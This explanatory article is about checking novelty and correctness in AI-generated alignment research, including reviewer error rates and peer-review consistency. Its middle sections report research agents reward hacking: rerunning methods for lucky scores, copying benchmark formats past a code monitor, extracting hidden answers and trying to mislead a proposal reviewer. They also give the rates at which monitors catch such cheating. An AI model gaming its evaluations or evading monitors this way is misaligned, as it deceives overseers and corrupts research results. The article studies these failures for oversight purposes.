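# How to verify novelty and correctness claims in AI-generated alignment research

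## What does it mean to verify AI-generated alignment research?

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend, and on testing whether they do. A researcher might look for a training method that stops a chatbot from flattering its users, build a test that shows when a model lies, or write an argument about how a more capable system could go wrong. Until recently, people did nearly all of this work. An automated alignment researcher (AAR) is an AI agent that proposes, runs and reports alignment experiments with little human direction. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu et al., April 2026) describes a team of such agents built on Claude, Anthropic's language model.

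AI agents produce what looks like ordinary research, with an idea, code, scores and a paper. Verifying it means finding out whether its claims are true. A novelty claim is that a result, method or idea did not appear in earlier work. A correctness claim is that a result is true and follows from the evidence or proof given. Scientists have long relied on peer review to check both, with other experts reading a paper before a journal or conference accepts it.

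### One finished piece of research

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AARs work on ten faults in small language models. One fault was deception in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. Deception here means that a model under pressure states something it otherwise treats as false. In the agent's example, the model correctly answers a neutral question about the capital of Australia with Canberra. It gives the false answer when the user offers it a $200 tip to say what they want to hear, or asks it to continue a document that names Sydney.

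The agent's best method collects the model's own answers to neutral questions, then trains the model to give the same answers when the prompt contains pressure. This training may also teach the model to contradict or ignore anything added to a question, including harmless instructions about format. To prevent this, the agent built pairs of examples that are identical except that a planted statement is true in one and false in the other. The model has to correct the false statement and continue from the true one. The full training set has between 2,000 and 2,600 examples.

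Before training, the agent wrote a short paper with a motivation, seven related works, the training objective, the data and the settings. The system froze this text before any result existed, so that the agent could not adjust its reasoning to fit the outcome. A separate program then scored the trained model on three parts of MASK, a public test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. For each part it computed the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

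share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that moves from 0.40 to 0.88 has closed 0.48 of the 0.60 gap, or 80%. The overall score is the geometric mean of the three shares (the cube root of their product), so it falls to zero if any part fails to improve. This method scored 82%.

### Four claims in one paper

Anyone who relies on that output accepts four claims:

- the idea is new;
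- the experiment ran as the paper describes;
- the conclusion follows from the results;
- the conclusion bears on the safety of a real system.

Correctness covers both how the experiment was run and whether the conclusions follow from it. It helps to distinguish all four because any one can fail while the other three hold.

Whether a method is new doesn't affect how well it works. If somebody had published the true-and-false pairing in 2024, Gemma would still have scored 82%, and a developer who wanted an honest model would have lost nothing. The case for novelty is modest here. Chen and colleagues asked experienced human researchers for ideas on the same fault, and the best human proposal shared the agent's core mechanism. Both write-ups cite earlier work on training a model to answer consistently. The agent gave the wrong title, year and authors for one of those papers, a preprint that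 the human researcher cited correctly. No benchmark score would reveal this error, which is in the passage a reader would use to judge what is new.

The experiment may also differ from its description. The agent declared that it had used no test material in training. If the code had in fact included questions modelled on MASK, the idea could still be new and the reasoning from the described set-up could still be sound, but the experiment described would not be the one that was run. Chen and colleagues guarded against this with a second AI system that compared each paper with its code and rejected any material difference. In ten of the study's 1,601 methods, the agent did build training data that copied a benchmark's format and tried to get it past the monitor. This is reward hacking, which means raising the measured score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. An AI system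 might also hide flaws on purpose to pursue some aim of its own, but honest error and reward hacking are the main concerns here.

A conclusion can claim more than genuine results support. The study rejected any method that significantly harmed the model's general abilities, and the deception method passed. But it was one of five methods that lost between 9.5 and 12 points on IFEval, an ability test that measures whether a model follows precise instructions. Those methods passed because the test used only 200 prompts, which gave each score a wide margin of error, and the study rejected a method only when the margins before and after training no longer overlapped. That took a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points. Passing the check therefore doesn't show that the method left the model's abilities intact, as Chen and colleagues point out in an appendix. They also note that the top score is the best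 of about 150 noisy measurements, which biases it upwards. Anthropic reports an average of 85% over several runs, so the 82% was not a fluke, but each run's figure is also the best of many measurements.

The study's wording also changed. Its first version was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later version dropped "reliably" and added "well-characterized". The main results were the same and nobody had found a faulty measurement, but the original claim was broader than the evidence supported.

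Finally, an experiment may be new, faithfully run and soundly argued, yet tell us little about any system that matters. Gemma-2-2B is tiny by current standards. The method did still work on a model 4.5 times larger and in simulated conversations that the agent had never optimised for, which is evidence of breadth. But Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks, and they describe all their evaluations as proxies for misbehaviour in actual use. A deeper difficulty is what Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, calls an evidence-of-absence problem. A capability paper has to show that a system can do something, but a safety claim has to rule out that it will, so the failures that remain after training matter more than the successes.

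### Crisp tasks and fuzzy tasks

Some claims are harder to check than others. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks have clear criteria, so people can verify success and experts reliably agree on the right answer. Their examples are proving a theorem and writing the code for an experiment. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. For example, most people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they could not write down the rule they use. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise when human judgement on it is also systematically flawed, so that asking more people does not bring the answer closer.

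Whether an experiment ran as described is a fairly crisp question, because a checker can compare the code with the text, rerun the code and see whether it gives the same number. A single earlier paper with the same method refutes a claim of novelty, but no search can fully confirm one, and experts disagree about how large a change counts as new. Inferences range across the whole scale: the arithmetic behind the IFEval margin is crisp, but whether another explanation fits the same results usually is not. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that saves a test for hidden scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model under test can read the name. The experiment runs as described, but it measures how the model behaves when it knows it is being watched.

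Judging whether research results apply to a real system is the clearest case of a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task. Nobody can safely release a dangerous model to see whether it misbehaves, so researchers study stand-ins, such as honesty tests and weaker models, and judge how far the results apply. Scientists have misjudged such questions for decades. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely accepted that an aether carried light waves, until experiments eventually corrected them. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment cannot rely on later experiments in the same way, because a mistaken overall safety assessment (an estimate of how likely a system is to be safe, based on many pieces of research) could lead a developer to release a misaligned system before anyone found the error.

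Giving agents only outcome-gradable tasks, those whose success a fixed measurement can score, makes the results crisp but still leaves a fuzzy judgement about what to measure. The first version of the deception study included the remark that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". The later version refers only to "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations", which is more accurate, since fallible humans had chosen the benchmarks. Wen and colleagues expect designing evaluations to become the bottleneck in alignment research. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, describes this design work as often the hardest part of empirical research, and groups it with conceptual work for the purposes of automation.

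In a 2025 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith draws the line differently from Bowkis and colleagues, arguing that much alignment research resembles normal science, where experiments test rival interpretations and humanity has a fairly good record of telling good work from bad. Carlsmith worries far more about conceptual research, where people can only think and argue. Carlsmith and Bowkis and colleagues all expect trouble where no test can settle a dispute in time, but they disagree about how much of the important work falls there. In the example above, Carlsmith's optimism applies to whether the method lowers deception on a given model, but less to what that result implies for a much more capable one.

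### Judging the paper or judging how it came about

Carlsmith also distinguishes output-focused from process-focused evaluation. Suppose a reader wants to know whether a string theory textbook written by some professors is accurate. Output-focused evaluation examines the book itself, by working through the equations. Process-focused evaluation examines what produced the book, including who the professors are, how they worked, and whether they had reason to mislead. In practice people mix the two, and they rely on process-focused evaluation when they cannot follow the equations.

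Readers of human research routinely rely on a researcher's record, often without noticing, for some assurance that she was trying to get the right answer rather than to please a reviewer. That assurance is harder to get with an AI agent, so readers must rely more on the paper itself. Carlsmith proposes substituting evidence about how a system's behaviour generalises, to judge whether an agent that does honest, careful work wherever people can check it can be expected to do the same where they cannot. Tests of behaviour and inspection of a model's internal workings both help answer that question.

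The deception study shows a more modest kind of process evidence. The frozen text, the comparison of code with paper, and the separate user account that kept hidden test data from the agent all support the claim that the experiment ran as described. They are much weaker evidence that the experiment is relevant, because an experiment can follow its procedure perfectly and still measure the wrong thing. The monitor that read the code ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that powered the agents, so trusting the procedure partly requires trusting that model.

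### What a reviewer finds and what a reviewer invents

Two numbers describe how well a person or a program spots errors. The detection rate is the share of real errors that the reviewer finds; researchers often measure it by planting known mistakes in papers. The false-positive rate describes how often a reviewer reports an error where there is none. Here are invented counts for a reviewer who reads 1,000 papers, 100 of which contain a serious error:

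| | Reviewer reports an error | Reviewer reports none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers with a serious error | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Sound papers | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

The detection rate is 60 out of 100, or 60%. The false-positive rate is 90 out of 900 sound papers, or 10%. Because sound papers are so much more common, 90 of the 150 reports, or 60%, are still false alarms. The false-positive rate and the share of reports that are false alarms appear in the research literature under similar names, so it is always worth checking what a figure is a share of. Neither the detection rate nor the false-positive rate means much alone, since a reviewer who reports an error in every paper has a detection rate of 100%.

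### Why volume matters

If there were ten times as many papers as in the table and the reviewer's error rates stayed the same, 400 flawed papers would get through instead of 40, and someone would have to investigate 1,500 reports. Bowkis and colleagues add that reviewers under pressure to clear a backlog may work faster and catch less, which would make the error rates worse.

AARs already work at roughly that scale. Five of them, running for up to 48 hours, produced the roughly 150 scored methods in the deception run. A person who spent an hour reading each paper would need almost four working weeks, without rerunning anything. Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs about $4 an hour in model usage, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers.

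Evidence from science at large points the same way, with some qualifications. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 scientists for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports that 41% of them said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research. Those stages include physical experiments, which alignment researchers mostly do not need. The figures on checking are more applicable to alignment research. Among scientists who save time with AI, 89% spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking its output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. Checking therefore takes up a significant part of the time saved, though for most of these scientists it is still a minor part. The sample came from online panels and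 may contain too many frequent users of AI. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) nonetheless treats the validation of AI-generated ideas as the biggest question that research agents raise for policymakers and science funders.

Peer review is under strain as well. Verma (2026) reports in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence received nearly 29,000 papers, about double the year before. The organisers tripled their programme committee to 28,000 people. Reviewer numbers therefore grew faster than submissions, but a committee that triples in a year must include many newcomers. In a social-media post, the computer scientist Djoerd Hiemstra (2026) gives a figure of 60,000 submissions for the 2027 International Conference on Learning Representations. Jones (2026) reports in *How can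 research platforms deal with the ‘slop’ deluge?* that the preprint server arXiv, where most AI papers first appear, has begun to cap how many papers one person may submit. AI-written text is surely not the only cause of this growth, and none of these counts is specific to alignment papers.

Alignment research seems to have received little outside checking even before AI agents began producing it. Navaie examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Only one person coded the papers, and the sample is very small, so the statistical upper limit on the true share of papers citing such a check is about 28%.

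## What happened when AI alignment research was checked?

Two Anthropic studies from 2026 record in detail what AARs produce and how much of it holds up. In both, the agents worked on tasks that can be graded by outcome, where errors should be easiest to find. In April, Wen and colleagues had nine agents work on one problem with one score. In August, Chen and colleagues extended the approach to ten problems and added stronger protection against cheating.

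### Nine agents and one score

Wen and colleagues chose weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a capable model with only a weaker model as its teacher. The teacher stands in for people, and the student for future AI systems more capable than their human supervisors. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, an open model with half a billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, which has about eight times as many. The models had to judge which of two chat replies people preferred, and whether solutions to maths problems and pieces of code were correct.

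The score was the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the gap between the weak teacher and a fully supervised strong model that a training method closes:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (fully supervised student's score − teacher's score)

Suppose the teacher judges 60% of cases correctly, and the student reaches 80% when it trains on correct labels. If the student learns only from the teacher and reaches 64.6%, it has closed 4.6 points of the 20-point gap, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.23. If it reaches 79.4%, its PGR is 0.97.

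The accuracies in this example are invented, but 0.23 and 0.97 are the study's main results, both on the chat data. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The agents, all running Claude Opus 4.6, reached 0.97 in five days, with 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. The 0.23 reflects careful tuning of existing methods, so it doesn't show what two people could have invented in the same time.

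Each agent worked in its own closed computing environment and shared findings and code with the others. The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as reweighting the training data. Without these starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached a little under three times the human score.

The researchers kept the correct labels off the agents' machines. Agents sent their predictions to a remote service, which returned a PGR, but they could do this as often as they liked, so the test data ended up guiding their search. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their test set had in effect become a validation set, data used to choose between methods. Limiting submissions suppressed the resulting abuses only when the limit was as low as about ten across hundreds of hours of work. The PGR of 0.97 is therefore partly due to selecting methods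 on the test data, and results on other data are a better guide to how well the methods work.

### How the methods did elsewhere

Wen and colleagues moved two of the methods from the chat data to maths and coding. They let themselves adjust settings, but not add or remove parts of a method. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study, reports that the best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, still twice the human-tuned result. The other scored 0.75 on maths but made the student worse at coding. It relied heavily on the student's own guesses before training, which were much poorer for code.

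The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score on a held-out evaluation by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The method requires the untrained model to show clear preferences between answers, and on production data those preferences were too weak to correct the labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to draw the preferences out, since they tried only one simple way of asking.

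According to Wen and colleagues, the method used in this trial scored 0.78 on the chat data, so the trial apparently provides little evidence about the method that scored 0.97. Anthropic's summary, however, describes the method used as the agents' most effective, so someone who read only the summary would think that the best method had failed at scale.

### Cheating that nobody predicted

The agents also found several ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. They exploited patterns in the data that happened to correlate with correct answers, picked random seeds that happened to score well, and extracted some hidden answers from the scoring service. On the coding task, they worked out answers without using either the teacher or the student. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these methods, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones.

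Anthropic reports that the researchers detected and disqualified these entries. Each dataset also had a safeguard, a test on data that differed in kind or difficulty from the training data. This test didn't reliably expose the shortcuts, because in maths and coding the same patterns also held in the test data. Wen and colleagues conclude that anyone using AARs should test the AARs' ideas on entirely new datasets.

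### Ten failures and a hidden test

Chen and colleagues studied ten faults: deception, sycophancy, compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals), obedience to instructions hidden in data, power seeking, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty. For each fault, the agents tried to improve a model's scores on three to five benchmarks at once. They knew the benchmarks' names and the model's starting scores but never saw the test questions. They also had to submit a trained model instead of a list of predictions, which removed one way of extracting answers.

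Each fault also had a further, secret benchmark that the agents' briefing never mentioned. These benchmarks, the frozen write-ups and the monitors that read the code made it hard to do well without changing how the model behaved.

Anthropic reports that the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap to a perfect score on the benchmarks the agents were working on. On the secret benchmark, the top method beat the untrained model on all ten faults. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

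Chen and colleagues also used the secret benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to examine further, so it was no longer an independent test of those methods. The independent evidence came from Petri, a tool that puts a model through simulated adversarial conversations. In these conversations, models trained with the chosen methods did better than the untrained model for almost every fault and conversation length.

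In a separate trial, an agent running Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, a more relevant target than a two-billion-parameter model. The agent tried more than 50 solutions in 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score. The released model, after Anthropic's full alignment training, reached 72% on the same measure. However, the agent was trying to raise the Petri score itself, so the 65% is weaker evidence than the Petri results in the main experiment. The trial also covered only the ten faults, and the agent could change only the training data.

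### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people for ideas. All had worked in technical AI safety for at least a year, and each had written a paper on at least one of the faults. They had up to eight hours to develop a proposal, and they submitted 30, covering seven of the ten faults. The team implemented each proposal and trained it from three random starts. For all seven faults, the agents' best method beat the best human one, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

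The agents could see a result and try again about 150 times, but the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result. For three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero. An agent whose method failed that check could change it and resubmit. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat the results as a direct comparison between agents and researchers. They add that researchers at leading AI companies might have more time, resources and incentive to develop strong ideas.

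Anthropic's figures for deception need the same care. The agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%. But the 85% is an average of the best methods from several runs, while the 20% is an average of all the proposals from six researchers. The agents' best method performed 20% better than the best human proposal.

The team also started 30 runs from a researcher's proposal and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups performed about equally well. This suggests that agents with a good literature survey and a fixed score gain little from being told where to start. It doesn't show that human ideas are worthless, because all the agents read the same literature first. Chen and colleagues also ran agents that had to satisfy an AI judge of novelty, with mixed results.

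Human direction seems to matter more when the task is deciding what to measure. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked an agent running one of Meta's models to build benchmarks for other research agents. The benchmark it built alone was too easy to reveal much, since Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100. With a detailed human specification and a chosen set of sources, the agent built two harder ones, on which the same model scored 65.9 and 84.4. A single sentence of human direction helped less. The unaided result comes from one run in which the agent also chose the subject, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Even so, the result fits Wen and colleagues' expectation that designing evaluations will become the bottleneck.

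### Why the best of 150 scores is too high

The 82% score for deception was the best of about 150 noisy measurements. A measured score is a method's true score plus some luck, and the standard error describes the typical size of the luck. The method with the highest score tends to be one that was lucky.

Suppose an agent tries 150 methods that are no better than guessing on a test with 200 yes-or-no questions. Each method's true score is 50%. The standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or about 3.5 points, so most of the scores will fall between 46% and 54%. But the best of the 150 scores will be, on average, about 2.6 standard errors above 50%. The agent can therefore expect to report a method that scores about 59%, an apparent gain of nine points, even though none of the methods work. A single useless method would score this high only about once in 200 tries.

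The bias grows slowly with the number of attempts. The best of four independent scores lies about 1.0 standard errors above the truth on average, and the best of 16 about 1.8. It also shrinks when the methods really differ, because a high score is then better evidence of a good method. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, set out a model of this. If the errors are independent, it reduces to:

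expected excess = k × e² / √(s² + e²)

Here e is the standard error, s is the standard deviation of the methods' true scores, and k depends on the number of attempts (about 2.6 for 150). If every method is useless, s is zero and the excess is 2.6 standard errors. If s is three times e, the excess falls to about 0.8 standard errors. The agents' scores in the August study climbed steadily over many hours, so their methods clearly differed in quality. The bias is probably small compared with the larger gains, though nobody has measured it in that study.

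Measurements elsewhere of how much selection inflates a score vary widely. Hu and Tang had small language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions, keeping any version that scored better. The final score overstated accuracy on fresh questions by 13 to 20 points with 16 test questions, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) puts the overstatement from reporting a winner's score from tuning at roughly 1 to 5 points. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) found much less in automated machine learning. Across 58 datasets, choosing the best of up to 80 candidates on the test data added 0.27 points on average, about a fifth of what a standard theoretical bound implied. The 2.6 standard errors in the example are best read as the overstatement to expect when no candidate is a real improvement.

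Hu and Tang removed the bias by scoring the first and last versions of an instruction on 64 new questions that were not used in the selection. This corrected the reported gain on average, but any single estimate was still off by about six points.

The agents exploited this bias too. In 26 of the 39 cases of cheating that Chen and colleagues confirmed, an agent reran the same method hoping for a luckier score. One agent described this in its reasoning as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model".

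### How much cheating the monitors missed

The 39 cases were 2.4% of 1,601 trajectories. A trajectory is the full record of an agent's work on one method, including its written reasoning. The cases included the repeated runs, the ten with copied benchmark formats, and eight in which agents tried to mislead the system reviewing their proposals. Some cases fell into more than one group. Only one of the 39, a lucky repeat of a method that already worked well, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported result.

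These are only the cases the monitor found. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor found most of them, because Claude Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal misbehaviour in its reasoning, but adds that this may not be true of future models.

In October, Li and colleagues published a harder test. They collected 169 records of research agents at work, all containing cheating, and asked models to identify the exact commands responsible. One of the 13 tasks was based on the weak-to-strong problem. A typical record had 264 commands, only one of which was a cheat. The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, found an average of 73% of the cheating commands in each record, and 70% of the commands it flagged were cheating. Claude Opus 4.8, which monitored the August agents, found 55%.

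The number of missed cases can't be calculated directly from that 55%. In 128 of the 169 records, a model had inserted the cheating, choosing covert and varied methods. A monitor may also overlook one command but still flag the run as suspicious. Chen and colleagues also used a more elaborate procedure, reading each long record in stages and then examining the flagged ones in full. Still, it would be unwise to treat 2.4% as the true rate.

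People can misjudge these runs as well. Researchers at Arcadia Impact, outside Anthropic, describe three of their own runs in *automated alignment runs are hard to study*. Each used four to six Claude agents, typically for about 16 hours, and produced around 200 submissions. In one run, the agents had to teach a model groups of linked concepts. The scores rose steadily, and the researcher in charge reported that all the agents had done valuable work. The team then paused copies of the agents' conversations and asked the agents what they were trying to do. One had begun optimising directly for the held-out score. Another had decided the score was mostly noise and submitted more than ten near-identical entries.

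The researcher made the opposite mistake on a more open-ended task, in which the agents had to gather evidence for a blog post and an AI judge scored the result. Nearly all the agents resubmitted the same text to exploit the judge's inconsistency, and the researcher dismissed this second run entirely. But by asking questions, the team found some real work in it, including an agent that had started to collect and analyse new data. Three runs can't show how common such misjudgements are, and the method relies on agents describing themselves honestly. The task had also fixed its conclusion in advance, which may have encouraged cheating. But in both runs, the researcher's overall judgement missed an important detail.

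### Are AI errors harder to spot than human ones?

Bowkis and colleagues argue that errors in AI-generated alignment research will be hard for people to notice, even if no agent is trying to sabotage it. One reason is that developers train models partly on human approval. Training makes the errors that reviewers notice rarer but doesn't penalize the ones they miss, so the remaining errors are increasingly ones that people don't see.

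For example, suppose a model makes 100 obvious errors and 100 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, which is half of the total. Training then removes the kinds of error that reviewers caught, leaving 10 obvious errors and 90 subtle ones. The research now has half as many errors, but reviewers will catch only 9 of each kind, or 18 out of 100. If they still believe that they catch half, they will conclude that 18 errors remain, when the actual number is 82.

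The number of missed errors fell from 100 to 82 in this example. It would rise only if training also made the model better at producing convincing mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues think this could happen on hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, where human approval is a poor sign of correctness.

They also expect agents to make unfamiliar mistakes, which reviewers used to human errors may not think to look for. For example, a model can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues in the writing, so the model under test might work out an experiment's purpose even if every file has a harmless name.

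The volume of research makes such errors harder to find, especially once agents start to design the measurements themselves. A flaw in a measurement then affects every later study that tries to improve the score. And solutions for very capable systems may eventually rest on concepts or patterns that people cannot follow at all. (Bowkis and colleagues also worry that agents with the same training will make the same mistakes, which matters most when someone combines many results.)

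The two Anthropic studies support some of this. Wen and colleagues knew their own datasets well and had tried to make them resistant to cheating, but they still failed to predict what the agents would do. They could recognise the cheating once they saw it. The agents' mistakes were surprising but not especially alien. One of them, trying many runs and keeping the luckiest, is something human researchers have long done.

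Volume was clearly a problem, since the August agents produced far more methods than a person could rerun. How open-ended the task is also seems to matter. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models and found unprompted reward hacking in 30.5% of attempts at open-ended research tasks, but 2.9% of attempts at narrow ones.

So far there is less sign of arguments that people cannot follow. Wen and colleagues found most of the agents' ideas simple and intuitive, and spent far less time understanding and verifying them than they would have needed to come up with them. They expect ideas that are harder to follow if developers reward only results. In their study, the methods stopped growing more complex while the scores were still rising, but in the August study the methods grew more complex throughout. At Arcadia Impact,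 the difficulty was the agents' writing, which used more and more private shorthand as each run went on, until even reasonable experiments were hard to understand.

Neither study provides much evidence about the argument from training, because the agents were trying to raise a score and nobody was retraining them on reviewers' opinions. The eight attempts to mislead the proposal reviewer do show that an agent may try to win approval dishonestly. The monitor caught these attempts at least partly because the agents had written down what they were doing. Any such count also includes only the errors that someone found, so a claim about undetected errors needs a test with known answers, such as planted errors or a later experiment that proves an earlier conclusion wrong.

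### Reasons for more optimism

Both studies came after Carlsmith wrote, but they mostly concern the kind of research that Carlsmith expects people to evaluate well. Experiments give feedback that doesn't depend on whether a reviewer found the paper convincing. Wen and colleagues believed that they had a strong method, but when they tried it on code, they found that it made the student worse, so no reviewer had to spot the flaw by reading. Formal methods can give similar feedback in mathematical work.

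Carlsmith also sets a lower immediate bar, which is research as good as that of the best human experts. People already judge such work with the help of AI tools. They wouldn't yet need to judge arguments far beyond human ability, which is what worries Bowkis and colleagues most. If automated researchers reached expert level in empirical work, they could run many experiments on methods for checking research. Better checking would make it safer to automate conceptual research, where experiments help less.

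People outside alignment research also have this problem. An agent that cheats on its tests or flatters its users is also a poor capabilities researcher, and companies that want to automate biology or engineering need to know whether the results are right. Carlsmith therefore expects companies to put a great deal of effort into evaluation.

Bowkis and colleagues are less hopeful about what that effort will produce. They report minimal progress so far on training agents to do fuzzy, hard-to-supervise tasks reliably. They think models have improved at loosely defined tasks such as writing because people can easily tell good writing from bad, so this improvement is little evidence about tasks where human judgement is systematically wrong. Carlsmith also accepts that mistakes in alignment may have worse consequences than mistakes in other sciences, and that better evaluation methods could arrive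 too late if AI companies automate capabilities research first.

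## How consistent and accurate are human reviewers?

Carlsmith's case for optimism starts from the fact that people already judge the work of the best human experts. They do much of this through peer review. Some researchers have tested peer review by giving the same paper to two separate groups of reviewers and comparing their decisions. Others have planted errors in a paper and counted how many the reviewers found.

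### One paper, two committees

The best-known tests of consistency come from the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a leading machine-learning conference. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) revisit an experiment they ran as its programme chairs in 2014. They picked about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random and sent each one to two independent committees. The committees disagreed on 43 (26%) of the 166 papers that completed the process. One committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44, but only 22 were accepted by both.

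*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger version of the experiment from 2021, with 882 papers. The organisers gave each paper two area chairs, who lead the discussion and recommend a decision, and twice the usual number of reviewers. They split these people at random between two copies of the paper, without telling them that a second copy existed.

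| | Second committee accepts | Second committee rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First committee accepts | 99 | 107 | 206 |
| First committee rejects | 96 | 580 | 676 |
| Total | 195 | 687 | 882 |

The 580 papers in the table that neither committee accepted include 118 that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews.

The committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23%. Most submissions are rejected, so most of the agreement was on papers that both committees rejected. But of the 401 acceptances the two committees made between them, 203, or 50.6%, were for papers the other committee rejected.

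If both committees had accepted papers by lottery at the same average rate, 22.7%, the second would have rejected 77.3% of the papers the first accepted. The real committees were therefore about a third of the way from a lottery to perfect agreement. In 2014, the second committee rejected 49% of the papers the first accepted, while a lottery would have rejected 74%. The 49% figure is imprecise because each committee accepted so few papers. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that a second committee would accept anywhere from 38% to a little over 60% of the papers the first accepted.

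The committees agreed least about which papers to highlight. In 2021, one committee chose 29 papers for talks and other special attention and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Of these 54 selections, 89% were not shared by the other committee, compared with 97% if the committees had chosen at random. They also considered how many people a paper might interest, so these were not purely judgements of quality. Still, the result is a bad sign for using reviewers to pick out the few best papers from a large pile of AI-generated research.

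Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the chairs of the disputed papers what had happened, and received answers about 99 of the 203. In 48% of the answers, the chair called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45% the chair stood by the original decision, and in 7% the chair thought the other committee was right. Some disputes arose because one committee had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as close earlier work, an incorrect proof or a flawed method. Those are failures to check novelty and correctness, but Beygelzimer and colleagues don't say how common they were.

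The design may have slightly exaggerated the disagreement, because some authors focused on answering the more favorable set of reviews. For 50 papers, they replied only to that set.

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment at a machine-learning conference since. In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) describes the two NeurIPS studies as the only direct measurements, and estimates the same quantity from public review scores for 36,113 papers at the International Conference on Learning Representations from 2017 to 2025. The method separates differences between papers from differences between reviewers, then simulates a second committee. It implies that two committees would disagree on 20% to 25% of papers, with no clear trend over the period. The true figure may be higher, because the method gave 21.9% when Huang checked it against the 2021 experiment, in which the real committees disagreed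 on 26.6% of the papers that weren't withdrawn.

### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement is hard to compare between studies because it depends on how many papers are accepted. Two committees that each accept 1% of papers at random will agree on 98% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The 2021 committees agreed on 77.0% of papers and would have agreed on 64.9% by chance, so their kappa was about 0.34.

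Individual reviewers agree less than whole committees do. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies of journals, covering 19,443 manuscripts, and found an average kappa of 0.17. In studies that used numerical scores, differences between manuscripts accounted for an average of 34% of the variation in scores (an intraclass correlation of 0.34), or 23% in a model that gave large studies more weight. Larger studies tended to find less agreement, so Bornmann and colleagues distrusted the studies that found high agreement.

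Critics of kappa object that it can be low even when reviewers rarely disagree. Suppose that two reviewers each reject 90 of the same 100 papers and agree on 84. They would agree on 82 by chance, so kappa is only 0.11. *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* uses a different version of kappa and concludes that reviewers at a German journal agreed substantially about which papers to accept, though not about which to reject. The choice of statistic can't explain the NeurIPS result, however, because the comparison with a lottery uses only the lists of accepted papers.

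Some of the lowest figures come from grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports Krippendorff's alpha, which is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Like kappa, alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, but it can handle many reviewers and numerical scores. Alpha was 0.08 for individual reviewers. After panels discussed the applications, it rose to 0.67 within panels but was −0.05 between panels, slightly worse than chance. Discussion had brought reviewers into agreement with their own panel but not with other panels, so agreement within one panel was almost no help in predicting what another would decide.

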